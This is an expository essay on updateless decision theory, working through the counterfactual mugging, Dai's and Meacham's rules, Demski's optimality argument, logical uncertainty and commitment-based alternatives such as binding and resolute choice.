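# Updatelessness and facts an agent learns only by meeting a problem

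## Choosing a policy before the facts are known

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent uses its starting beliefs to pick a complete plan for everything it might observe, then follows the plan for what it does observe. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the later work has appeared. Its two best-known rivals are causal decision theory, under which an agent should take the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory, under which it should take the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The forum's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), explains that Dai's theory responds to a fault in both rivals, which is that an agent following either one can want one thing in advance and the opposite when the time comes to act.

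An *act* is something an agent does on a single occasion, such as handing over some money. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before making any of these observations, and *updating* means replacing them with probabilities that take an observation into account. Someone who gave rain a 30 per cent chance and then hears it on the roof updates to near certainty. An *updateful* agent chooses the act that is best by its new beliefs, while an *updateless* agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and follows it whatever it then observes. The two agents usually act the same way. For example, "take an umbrella if it rains" is a good policy by the prior, and taking the umbrella is a good act once the rain has started. They act differently when something in the world depends on what the agent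 would have done in circumstances that did not arise.

### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov gave the standard case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that never lies and can predict people's decisions, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 after tails. Nesov stipulates that the deal is unique, so the agent gains nothing from a reputation for paying.

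Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A policy of refusing is worth $0, since Omega then neither pays nor collects. After the coin lands tails, the agent can no longer receive the $10,000, and paying loses $100.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
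| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updateless agent pays. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the rule behind that answer precisely. In slightly simpler notation, the agent chooses the policy f that maximises

Σ P(outcome given f) × U(outcome)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes, P is the prior probability that an outcome comes about if the agent follows f, and U is the value the agent places on that outcome. No observation appears anywhere in the expression. The agent can do the whole calculation before it has seen anything, and afterwards it only has to look up the act that the winning policy assigns to what it sees.

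An updateful agent maximises a similar sum, but over acts instead of policies, and with probabilities updated on the observation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that both differences matter. Suppose the agent compares policies, but only after updating on tails. Heads now has probability zero, so the policy of paying is worth 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100, and the agent refuses to pay, just as it did when comparing acts.

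An agent that does not update on what it observes can also go wrong if it still chooses one act at a time. Dai's first version of UDT worked this way, and the LessWrong entry describes a case where it fails. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, while also simulating what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. An agent whose prior leads it to expect its counterpart to take the $10 may do the same to avoid a mismatch. Dai's second version compares whole policies and picks "take $20 either way", which yields $20.

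The mugging also shows what updateless theorists think is wrong with the updateful agent. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if its earlier self never wants to bind its later self to a different choice. People often fail this test for ordinary reasons such as impatience. Someone may prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but once the year is up, prefer $100 now to $200 next week. In the mugging, an updateful agent fails the test even if it is not impatient. If it learned of the game early enough, it would gladly sign a contract to pay after tails, and if it cared only about expected money, it would give up to $4,950 for the chance to sign. After seeing tails, it would want to get out of the contract, even though its tastes had not changed and it had only learned how the coin fell.

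How early an agent must commit depends on its decision theory. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by copying the agent. A causal decision theorist will agree to pay if it can commit before the copying, because the commitment will affect the copy. It will refuse if the offer to commit comes after the copying, even if the coin has not yet been revealed. An evidential decision theorist will normally still agree at that stage, because its choice is evidence about the copy's, and will refuse only after seeing tails. The LessWrong entry adds that either agent might pay after all if it thought it could be the copy in Omega's simulation.

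Some decision theorists see no conflict between updateful theories and UDT because they answer different questions, since updateful theories evaluate acts whereas UDT evaluates policies. Abram Demski (2026) resists this view in *Coherent Care*. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so advice that sets some of those decisions against others is bad for the agent as a whole. That seems a fair complaint about the updateful agent with its contract, but it leaves open which beliefs should define the common purpose when the agent's beliefs change.

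### Facts that arrive with the problem

The choice is easy for an agent that can sign the contract before the coin lands. Nesov deliberately ruled this out by having the agent in his story first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so it never had a chance to sign anything or even think the matter over beforehand.

In theory, this makes no difference to UDT. The LessWrong entry describes a UDT agent as one that behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to consider them all explicitly beforehand. But McAllister's version of the rule starts from a specified set of inputs the agent might receive, and an agent that has never heard of predictors won't have included Omega's offer in that set or prepared a policy for it. If the agent's prior contains no predictors, it is also unclear what that prior implies about the offer.

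*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this sort of ignorance as the normal condition of any real agent. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and the true state of affairs will usually lie outside the hypotheses it can consider. The paper contrasts this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which assigns some probability to every computable environment but which no computer could run.

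A fact is *idiosyncratic* if it is particular to one problem and the agent learns it only on meeting that problem. Earlier writers used other names for parts of this idea. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post about agents that reason under limited computation, refers to "critical information" that should arrive only after the agent has settled its policy. Economists use "unawareness" for possibilities missing entirely from a person's beliefs. It helps to sort idiosyncratic facts by why the agent lacked them.

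Some of these facts are outcomes of a familiar kind of chance event, such as the coin landing tails. Before any toss, an agent that knows about coins has a probability for tails and can write down a response to each outcome.

Other facts are answers to calculations. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, treating an even digit as heads and an odd one as tails. An agent that knows the definition of pi has all the information it needs to find the digit, but until it does the calculation, it can reasonably assign a probability of one half to each of odd and even. Theorists call this logical uncertainty. The case is awkward because the agent can learn the digit by thinking, without observing anything new.

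An agent may also face possibilities she never conceived. A trader who has no notion that anyone could predict her decisions has assigned Omega no probability at all, not even a low one. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on agents who revise their picture of what causes what, models how far such a person can prepare. She may well suspect that she is missing something. In the model, she assigns each available act a probability of turning up something inexplicable, and she puts a value on having her world view overturned. But she cannot say what she would observe or what the world would look like afterwards. She can therefore prepare for surprise in general, perhaps by experimenting more if she expects discoveries to be worth having, but she cannot include the instruction "if a predictor asks for $100 after tails, pay" in her policy.

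An agent can learn several of these facts in one encounter. The trader learns that such a predictor exists, which is a possibility she had never conceived. She also learns the odds and a chance outcome, that the coin fell tails. An early reply to Nesov, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), asked where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from, and noted that the agent gets it from Omega, who says that the coin was fair. An agent that pays is therefore already using much of what it learned on meeting the problem, including the rules of the game, the fairness of the coin and Omega's honesty, and sets aside only the result of the toss.

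### What a better decision-maker would have chosen

One natural proposal is that an agent facing an unforeseen problem should do what a better decision-maker with the same values would have chosen for it beforehand. The trader never considered Omega, but a wiser adviser might have, and would then have told her to pay. "Better" can mean several things, and each meaning has different drawbacks.

The adviser might have the same beliefs and hypotheses as the agent but compute more of what follows from them, including the best response to many offers the agent never considered. This is the most modest improvement, since it adds nothing that the agent was not in some sense already committed to. Even so, it causes a problem in the version of the mugging that uses pi, because a sufficiently fast adviser will have computed the trillionth digit and will advise against paying if it is odd.

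The adviser might instead think of more possibilities, such as predictors. It then has to judge how likely they are, which depends on which predictors it has in mind. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Let p be the chance that the agent meets No-mega and 1 − p the chance that it meets Omega. The policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 per cent. Other commenters disagreed about whether meeting Omega should change this calculation. One said that Omega's arrival made No-mega irrelevant, and another objected that an agent who reasons this way is updating after all. Both had a point. An adviser that thinks of Omega and leaves out No-mega only because Omega is the one who turned up has used the encounter as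 evidence as well as a source of new ideas.

Or the adviser might have a better prior over the same possibilities. Suppose the agent grew up with the superstition that a stranger's coin almost never lands heads, and gives heads a probability of 1 in 1,000. By that prior, the expected value of paying is 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100, a loss of about $90, so even a strictly updateless agent refuses. An adviser who knows how coins behave gives heads a probability of 1/2 and says to pay. The adviser's prior seems plainly better, and it is hard to see why the agent should keep acting on a superstition it no longer believes.

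The problem with this proposal is that a better decision-maker could have more accurate beliefs about the coin than a one-half probability of heads. If q is the probability of heads, paying is worth q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100, which is positive only when q is greater than 1 in 101. An adviser who had watched Omega's thumb closely enough to put heads at 1 in 200 would advise refusing. An adviser who also knew that the coin fell tails would have the most accurate beliefs of all, and would refuse, as the updateful agent does, because paying would be worth exactly −$100. So the proposal works only if the decision-maker is better in some respects but remains ignorant in another, and calling it "better" doesn't specify what it should be ignorant of.

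The agent also can't settle the matter by looking at how its choices turn out. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems in which the deciding agent itself gains by choosing from an earlier point of view from problems like the mugging, in which the gain goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes in. After tails, the agent receives no $10,000, so the claim that paying was worthwhile rests entirely on the prior. That claim gives someone who doubts the prior no independent reason to pay.

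Demski considers UDT's need for a prior a real drawback. Causal and evidential decision theory can recommend an action from the agent's present beliefs and options (and, in the causal case, its beliefs about causes), but UDT also needs a prior, which the description of a problem does not supply. He considers it an open question which mathematical truths that prior should include. In the bet on the digit of pi, for example, an agent whose prior included no arithmetic could not evaluate Omega's offer, while one whose prior included all of arithmetic would already know the digit.

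*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* deals with this by having the agent wait until its beliefs are sensible, then choose its policy before the critical information comes in. The post calls this "a dirty trick" because its success depends on picking the right moment. The method works reasonably well for the digit of pi, since computing a remote digit takes time and the agent can stop before reaching it. It helps less with the coin, because Omega explains the game and announces tails in the same speech, so the agent never knew about the game without also knowing the result. Choosing a policy "beforehand" would therefore mean reasoning from a state of knowledge the agent was never in.

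## Following the policy that was best by the original beliefs

On the fully updateless view, it doesn't matter that an agent meeting Omega unprepared learns the rules and the result together. The agent can still work out which policy was best by its prior, then take the action that policy assigns to the facts it has learned. Dai's theory works this way, and the philosopher Christopher Meacham developed a very similar one at about the same time.

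### Dai's two versions

Dai's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, dates from August 2009, about five months after Nesov's counterfactual mugging. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and a string of symbols, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It has to choose an output string, Y.

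Everything the agent has ever learned is therefore in X. An updateful agent would treat X as evidence about which world it is in. Dai's agent uses X only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. McAllister shows how this works in the first version of the theory, UDT1. The agent cares about how a collection of computer programs will run, and a component called the "mathematical intuition", M, estimates how they would run if the agent gave a certain answer. The value of answering Y to input X is

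Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where E stands for one complete account of how all the programs run, U(E) is the value of that account, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm were to return Y on receiving X.

In the mugging, X includes Omega's speech and the news that the coin landed tails. If the algorithm would respond to X by paying, Omega collects $100 in the history where the coin lands tails and pays $10,000 in the history where it lands heads. Both histories keep their probability of one half because the agent uses X only to identify which input it is responding to. The second version, UDT1.1, evaluates whole policies in the same way, instead of single outputs. Neither version requires the agent to do this calculation before X arrives.

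*Another attempt to explain UDT* gives a more intuitive version of the idea. Someone who wakes up unsure whether it is Monday or Tuesday can act as though it were both, and as though they were all their copies at once. Likewise, the person facing Omega decides for both the heads world and the tails world.

### Planning after the problem arrives

An agent could instead try to protect itself by finding the most general promise that would cover problems like the mugging and making it as soon as possible. But Omega may have made its prediction before the agent existed, in which case no promise would come early enough to influence the prediction. The agent would also have to decide in advance what to do in every detail of every situation it might face.

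The updateless agent avoids both difficulties by planning only after it meets the problem, from a state of knowledge that it reconstructs. In the mugging, it sets aside the news that the coin landed tails, chooses the policy of paying on tails, then takes the news into account again and pays.

It hardly matters if the agent has never thought about predictors, or if its prior gives Omega's game only a tiny probability. Suppose the prior puts the chance of ever facing the game at one in a billion. Two policies that differ only in how they answer Omega lead to the same results in every history without Omega, so those histories cancel out of the comparison. Paying still has the higher expected value, by a billionth of $4,950. The agent can therefore leave the rest of its policy undecided until it needs it.

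This shortcut fails if the answer to Omega also affects what happens elsewhere, as it would if No-mega might be rewarding people who refuse. The agent must then include those histories in the comparison. The shortcut also fails if the prior gives the game zero probability, because every answer to Omega then has the same value and the prior gives no basis for choosing among them.

Setting a fact aside while choosing a policy is different from ignoring it. Suppose an urn holds either 90 per cent red balls and 10 per cent blue, or the reverse, with equal probability. The agent has drawn a red ball and put it back. It may draw again, gaining 1 point if the second ball is red and losing 2 if it is blue. An agent that ignored the first draw would still think red and blue equally likely, so it would expect to lose half a point and would decline.

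An updateless agent considers how it should respond to each colour it might have drawn. Suppose the rules would have been the same after a blue ball, with 1 point for a match and a loss of 2 for a mismatch. The two balls match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so a policy of always drawing again has an expected score of 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46 points. The agent therefore draws again, as an updateful agent would, but it uses the colour of the first ball only as an input to its policy.

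### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010) arrived at a similar rule in *Binding and Its Consequences* while arguing about agents who cannot bind themselves to a course of action. The draft of that paper, from May 2009, is almost three months older than Dai's post.

He begins with a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Eve's enjoyment of each piece equals its size, so she gains 1/2 a unit from the first, 1/4 from the second, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, and with it 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more leaves her slightly better off. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should therefore take each piece,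 and she ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne did not think this was a fault in the theories. In their view, Eve merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself irrevocably to stopping at some point. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and that the theories' good advice there does not excuse their bad advice here. The excuse would be fair if every decision rule led an Eve who can't bind herself to disaster, so he constructs a rule that doesn't.

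Under this rule, an agent performs the act that it would have wanted to bind itself to. A *comprehensive strategy*, in Meacham's terms, assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, values and available acts that the agent might come to have. The *cohesive expected utility* of a strategy CS is

Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows CS, and iu(w) is the value the agent initially places on w. The agent performs the act picked out by a strategy that maximises this sum. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so there is a version of the rule for each camp. Dai's theory goes further than either, because it treats the agent as an algorithm and considers what follows mathematically from its outputs.

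A betting case from Arntzenius, which Meacham also discusses, shows what an evidential decision theorist would gain by following such a rule. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. The Red Sox look better after either announcement, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. An evidential decision theorist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the series. Someone who follows the strategy that was best before the announcements always bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

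In the betting case, the bettor's own winnings go up, whereas in the mugging the gain goes to a self who saw heads. The betting case is therefore better evidence for anyone who doubts that imaginary winnings count. But it is evidence only against evidential decision theory, because a causal decision theorist ignores the announcements and also bets on the Yankees.

Meacham stresses that his rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. It also accounts for what the agent has learned, because a strategy's inputs include the agent's current beliefs. The trader who had never heard of predictors now believes that Omega is honest, that the coin was fair and that it fell tails. A comprehensive strategy already assigns an act to someone with exactly those beliefs, even if she never wrote the strategy down.

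Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current beliefs, not its initial ones. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. He thinks cohesive decision theory should be judged by whether its advice is intuitively correct. This answers the objection as he states it, but it helps little against someone whose firmest intuition is that handing Omega $100 after tails is foolish.

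He admits that the rule also has odd results. In one example, a woman likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The strategy "go to the bar and don't drink" is better than staying at home, so the rule recommends going. It evaluates each strategy as though she will follow it, even though she thinks she probably won't follow this one.

The rule also depends on what counts as the agent's initial beliefs. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent ever had. He prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities an agent ought to have with no evidence. Another option, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Either option would help the trader, who could consult a prior that included predictors even though her own beliefs never did. But the ideal subject is in effect the better decision-maker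 again, and someone still has to specify what that subject doesn't know.

Another of Meacham's examples shows why it matters which facts the initial beliefs include. A predictor puts $1 million in the first of two transparent boxes only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. It always puts $1,000 in the second. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes whatever they see, so they usually find only the $1,000. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself beforehand would promise to take only the first box. But if her initial beliefs already included the contents of both boxes, she would have no reason to make the promise. Likewise, an updateless agent gains nothing from going back to its prior if the prior already includes the fact that would lead it to reject the policy.

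### Optimal for each problem, given the right prior

Arguments like Meacham's compare how different agents fare in the same situation, but it is not always clear that the situation is the same. Demski addresses this by defining what it means to put an agent into a decision problem.

Demski uses *decision-point* for an agent's beliefs and values at a particular moment, together with the acts available to it. Meacham and many other philosophers call this a decision problem. A *decision procedure* takes a decision-point and returns an act. Demski instead defines a *decision problem* as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility, possibly with some randomness. The function can call the procedure at several decision-points, but it cannot read the procedure's source code.

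The counterfactual mugging fits this definition easily. The function tosses a coin and, whichever way it lands, calls the procedure at the decision-point where the agent has seen tails. If the answer is "pay", the function subtracts $100 after tails and adds $10,000 after heads. The call after heads corresponds to Omega's prediction.

The definition also exposes a flaw in the Smoking Lesion, another standard case, in which a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smokers often get cancer, although smoking does them no harm. A causal decision theorist who enjoys smoking will smoke. But if she knows that she follows causal decision theory, she knows she will smoke whether or not she has the lesion, so the statistics linking smoking to the lesion cannot apply to her. The case gives her beliefs that her decision theory makes false, and Demski thinks it unfair to count the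 result against a theory.

He proposes a condition, *observation calibration*, to rule this out. Each time the function calls the procedure, it supplies an observation and beliefs, and the beliefs must match the true probabilities given that observation. The true probabilities are those in the worlds that the function generates with this same procedure inside it. The agent's utility estimates must match in the same way. The condition does not apply to observations with probability zero.

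The mugging passes this test, although the Smoking Lesion fails it for a causal decision theorist. An agent that has seen tails is certain of tails, and the coin did land tails in every world where that observation is true. The function also calls the procedure with "tails" after the coin has landed heads, but the condition allows this because it requires the beliefs to fit the observation, which can be part of Omega's hypothetical.

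UDT's optimality then follows almost from the definitions. The function depends only on a procedure's answers, so two procedures that give the same answers do equally well on average. If UDT's prior matches the problem's true probabilities, it picks the set of answers with the highest average utility, so no other procedure can do better on average.

Following the policy that was best by the original beliefs does not give a single procedure that is best for every problem. Suppose one mugging uses a fair coin and another uses a coin that lands heads only once in 200 tosses. After tails, the agent is certain of tails in both. If its present beliefs contain no record of how the coin was weighted, the two decision-points are identical, and any procedure that depends only on the decision-point must pay in both games or refuse in both. Either choice is wrong in one game, because paying is the better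 policy with the fair coin but has an expected value of 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 with the biased coin, an expected loss of $49.50. UDT can get either game right, but only if a suitable prior is built into the procedure.

Demski also considers a condition that is more favorable to updateful theories. Under *subjective-state calibration*, an agent's beliefs must reflect how often the procedure is called with that state of mind in each kind of world, including calls that Omega only imagines. In the mugging, one call comes after heads and one after tails, so by a simple count the agent should think it equally likely that it is facing Omega and that Omega is imagining it. A causal decision theorist with those beliefs would pay, because its answer might earn the $10,000. How to count the calls is controversial, however. Demski regards observation calibration as the more general condition,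 though he allows that the two may be equally expressive.

The optimality result is a very strong argument for UDT, but it applies to an agent that already understands its situation. Demski acknowledges that real agents can be deeply mistaken about their situation and that learning does not always correct them. He also allows that an agent might refuse Omega because it cares only about the real world, so it learns something about what it values when it learns how the coin fell. He hasn't fully worked out that idea.

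### The calculator

Updateless reasoning also has surprising consequences for mathematical facts. Suppose a student must say on a test whether a complicated formula gives an even or an odd number. She thinks the two are equally likely, so she checks with a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. It shows "even". Omega then tells her about the same test in the world where the calculator showed "odd". She must decide what Omega will write on the answer sheet in that world, regardless of what her counterpart there would have written.

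Writing "even" on that sheet too seems right, because the student is 99 per cent sure that the formula gives an even number, and a formula cannot give an even number in one world and an odd one in another. We can test this by comparing the two policies from before she looked at the display, with a correct answer scoring 100.

| Formula | Display | Probability | Write "even" on both sheets | Write what each display shows |
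|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | 0.495 | 100 | 100 |
| Even | "odd" | 0.005 | 100 | 0 |
| Odd | "odd" | 0.495 | 0 | 100 |
| Odd | "even" | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average score** | | | **50** | **99** |

Writing "even" on both sheets is right only if the formula is even, which has a prior probability of one half. The student should therefore have Omega write "odd" on the other sheet, although she is nearly certain that "odd" is wrong. Her certainty came from a display that would have shown a different answer in the world she is deciding about.

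The score of 50 depends on Omega appearing only to students whose calculators show "even". Suppose instead that many worlds contain the same test, each with its own calculator, and that Omega visits one at random and copies the answer on that world's display onto all the other sheets. That display is right 99 per cent of the time, so copying it also scores 99 on average, although a single faulty calculator could now put the wrong answer on every sheet. To evaluate her policy, the student needs to know how Omega chooses whom to visit. She can use what she learns about this from the encounter, but she has to set aside the reading on her own display.

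### How much to forget

Doing a sum in one's head is similar to reading the answer off a calculator. A person can also make mistakes, and a counterpart who made a different mistake would have reached a different answer. By the reasoning of the calculator case, an updateless agent should sometimes set aside the results of its own calculations as well as what it has seen.

An agent that departs from the policy that was best by its original beliefs can lose a great deal. Suppose one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, and a digit of pi determines which of them controls the universe. The winner can keep control and make 10¹⁰ of what it wants, or give way, in which case the loser gets 10²⁰ of what it wants. The two agents reason alike, so either both would give way on winning or neither would. Before computing the digit, each agent values giving way at 0.5 × 10²⁰ and keeping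 control at only 0.5 × 10¹⁰. But once the paperclip agent has worked out that it won, it knows that giving way will get it no paperclips. If it acts on that knowledge, and its rival would do the same, neither agent can get the 10²⁰.

An agent that forgets everything before choosing a policy may lose the knowledge it needs to choose one, though starting from complete ignorance would seem safest. Without arithmetic, it cannot evaluate Omega's offer and may be unable to write down a policy at all, even if length were no obstacle. It may also lose its values. For example, someone who wants other people to be happy will struggle to express that aim after forgetting what people are.

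Dai now counts this among the theory's unsolved problems. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious form of updatelessness about logical facts work. He adds that UDT assumes an agent with access to its own source code, which humans lack. He is no longer sure the theory is on the right track.

In practice, then, an agent has to decide which knowledge to keep and which to set aside. This amounts to choosing a more ignorant agent and following that agent's decision. The choice can't be based on what the ignorant agent would recommend. If the agent facing Omega tried out several degrees of ignorance after seeing tails and picked one under which it would keep its $100, it would still be choosing by its updated beliefs.

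## Updating as usual and making commitments when possible

An updateful agent uses everything it knows, so it never has to decide how much to ignore. If it foresees that it will later want to make a choice it now opposes, it can try to commit in advance to choosing differently. Defenders of this approach agree that commitments can be very valuable, but they deny that an agent should act as though it had made one when it hasn't.

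### Why present beliefs should decide

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a case of blackmail to argue against functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. A man has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay and seldom blackmails people who won't. But the man is certain he will never be in this position again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory he should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the man has already been blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

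Ignoring present knowledge can do an agent far more harm than losing a dollar. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied adapts a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover the room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected the agent to take the right-hand one on seeing a bomb, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor makes a mistake once in 10²⁴ cases. The agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

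Before an agent looks in the boxes, a policy of taking the left-hand box even if it contains a bomb seems attractive. The box will almost certainly be empty, so the policy avoids an afternoon of cleaning up glitter at a tiny risk of death. Anyone willing to run that risk should adopt the policy, and will then burn to death if the predictor has made a mistake. An updateful agent who sees the bomb takes the glitter instead and survives.

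An agent that acts on its present beliefs can still take its future choices into account. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a bank that makes a man infinitely many offers within an hour. Each time, it gives him ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. Each offer leaves him nine roubles richer, yet if he accepts them all he ends up with nothing, because he burns every rouble at some point. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. An updateful agent can consider this, and so can see when restricting its later choices would leave it better off.

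### What binding can do

Satan offers Eve ever smaller pieces of apple, and she can lose Eden even if she foresees her later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues explain her loss by how much control she has over those choices. If she can bind herself irrevocably, she might commit to taking only the first million pieces. Any such limit keeps her in Eden, though none is best, because a limit one piece higher would always be better. If she can't bind herself but believes that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it.

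She must take every piece only if she is sure that her present choice doesn't influence her later ones. An ordinary resolution won't help her in that case, because after a million pieces she will be free to take another and will have good reason to.

Arntzenius and colleagues compare this Eve to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about her interests. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he helps her most by recommending his piece. Together the advisers get her expelled, even though none of them makes a mistake. An evidential decision theorist would disagree with adviser 37's recommendation if he thinks he resembles the others, because his refusal would then be a sign that they refuse too.

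The three philosophers, who are causal decision theorists, won't add a standard for judging Eve's choices as a sequence. In their view, such a standard could not motivate anyone, because people face decisions one at a time. The binding Eve needs would also have to be extraordinarily strong. If she resolves to stop but still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, then with probability one she will take infinitely many.

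People bind themselves in more ordinary ways too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who joins a pension scheme that penalizes withdrawals, because she knows she would otherwise spend the money. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Such arrangements can be expensive, and they require knowing roughly what one is guarding against.

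Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that binding can be the right choice but denies that a bound agent decides anything later. Newcomb's problem is the earlier game with $1,000 in one box and perhaps $1 million in the other, except that the second box is opaque. An agent that hears of the game before the prediction should bind itself to take only the opaque box, if it can. Schwarz says it will later carry out this plan like an automaton. So a rational agent may end up taking only the opaque box, but it can't rationally decide to.

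An agent's makers can often get the same behaviour by changing what the agent cares about. Schwarz's example is a prisoner whose clone faces the same choice. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish causal decision theorist confesses, because that shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does.

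Now suppose she cares about the clone's sentence as much as her own, and so wants the lowest total. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if she does too and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years whatever she does. She therefore has a reason to stay silent and none to confess, even without a commitment. Likewise, a man with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have favoured such traits instead of a different decision theory. This explains well why people cooperate and resist threats, but it gives the selfish prisoner no reason to stay silent.

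### Keeping a plan because one made it

In Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, an agent adopts a plan and keeps to it later, even if another act has come to look better. This requires neither external constraints nor new values. The standard test is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay $1 million tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. Nobody has to drink it to keep the money.

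An agent that chooses afresh in the afternoon won't drink the toxin. It can foresee this at midnight, so it can't sincerely form the intention to drink and doesn't get the money. A resolute agent forms the intention, collects the million and drinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves its concerns best, even when a different act would serve them better at the time. On this view, drinking is rational for someone who did well to adopt the plan. Critics object that it is absurd to drink a toxin for money already in the bank.

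McClennen argues that the later self should cooperate because the plan benefits both selves. This is true of the toxin, since the person drinking it is a million dollars richer. It is less clear in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose an agent resolves to pay Omega and the coin then lands tails. The resolution had an expected value of $4,950 when she made it, but it leaves her later self $100 poorer than if she had never made it. A resolute agent will pay if she keeps every plan she was right to adopt, but will refuse if she keeps only plans that also benefit her later self.

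In either form, resolute choice normally starts from a plan the agent actually made. McClennen also raised the possibility of asking what the agent *would* have resolved if it had considered the matter earlier. That would bring his theory very close to updatelessness and raise the same question of what the imagined earlier self is assumed to know.

### One commitment for problems not yet imagined

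An agent that can't foresee Omega's game could still cover it with a broad commitment to act, from now on, as its present self would have wanted. Schmied proposes a similar commitment, called "the great commitment", and recommends making it as soon as possible. It lets an agent keep an ordinary theory of which acts are rational and treat commitments as a separate subject.

Parfit's hitchhiker is the clearest example of the benefit. A man is dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver who is nearly perfect at predicting people will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 on arrival. If he would decide afresh at the cash machine, he wouldn't pay, so she leaves him in the desert. He gets the ride if he has already made the blanket commitment, even if he had never thought about deserts or drivers.

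However, an agent has to interpret the commitment before following it. Suppose the trader who has never heard of predictors makes this commitment on Monday and meets Omega on Tuesday. She had no wishes about Omega on Monday, so she must ask what she would have wanted if someone had explained the game to her. She would have wanted to pay if the explanation included the rules and the fairness of the coin, but not if it also included the result. On Monday, she could add that her imagined earlier self knows the rules of any game but not how its chance events turn out. This helps somewhat, and she can write it without knowing about predictors, but she will still have to sort what Omega tells her into rules and results.

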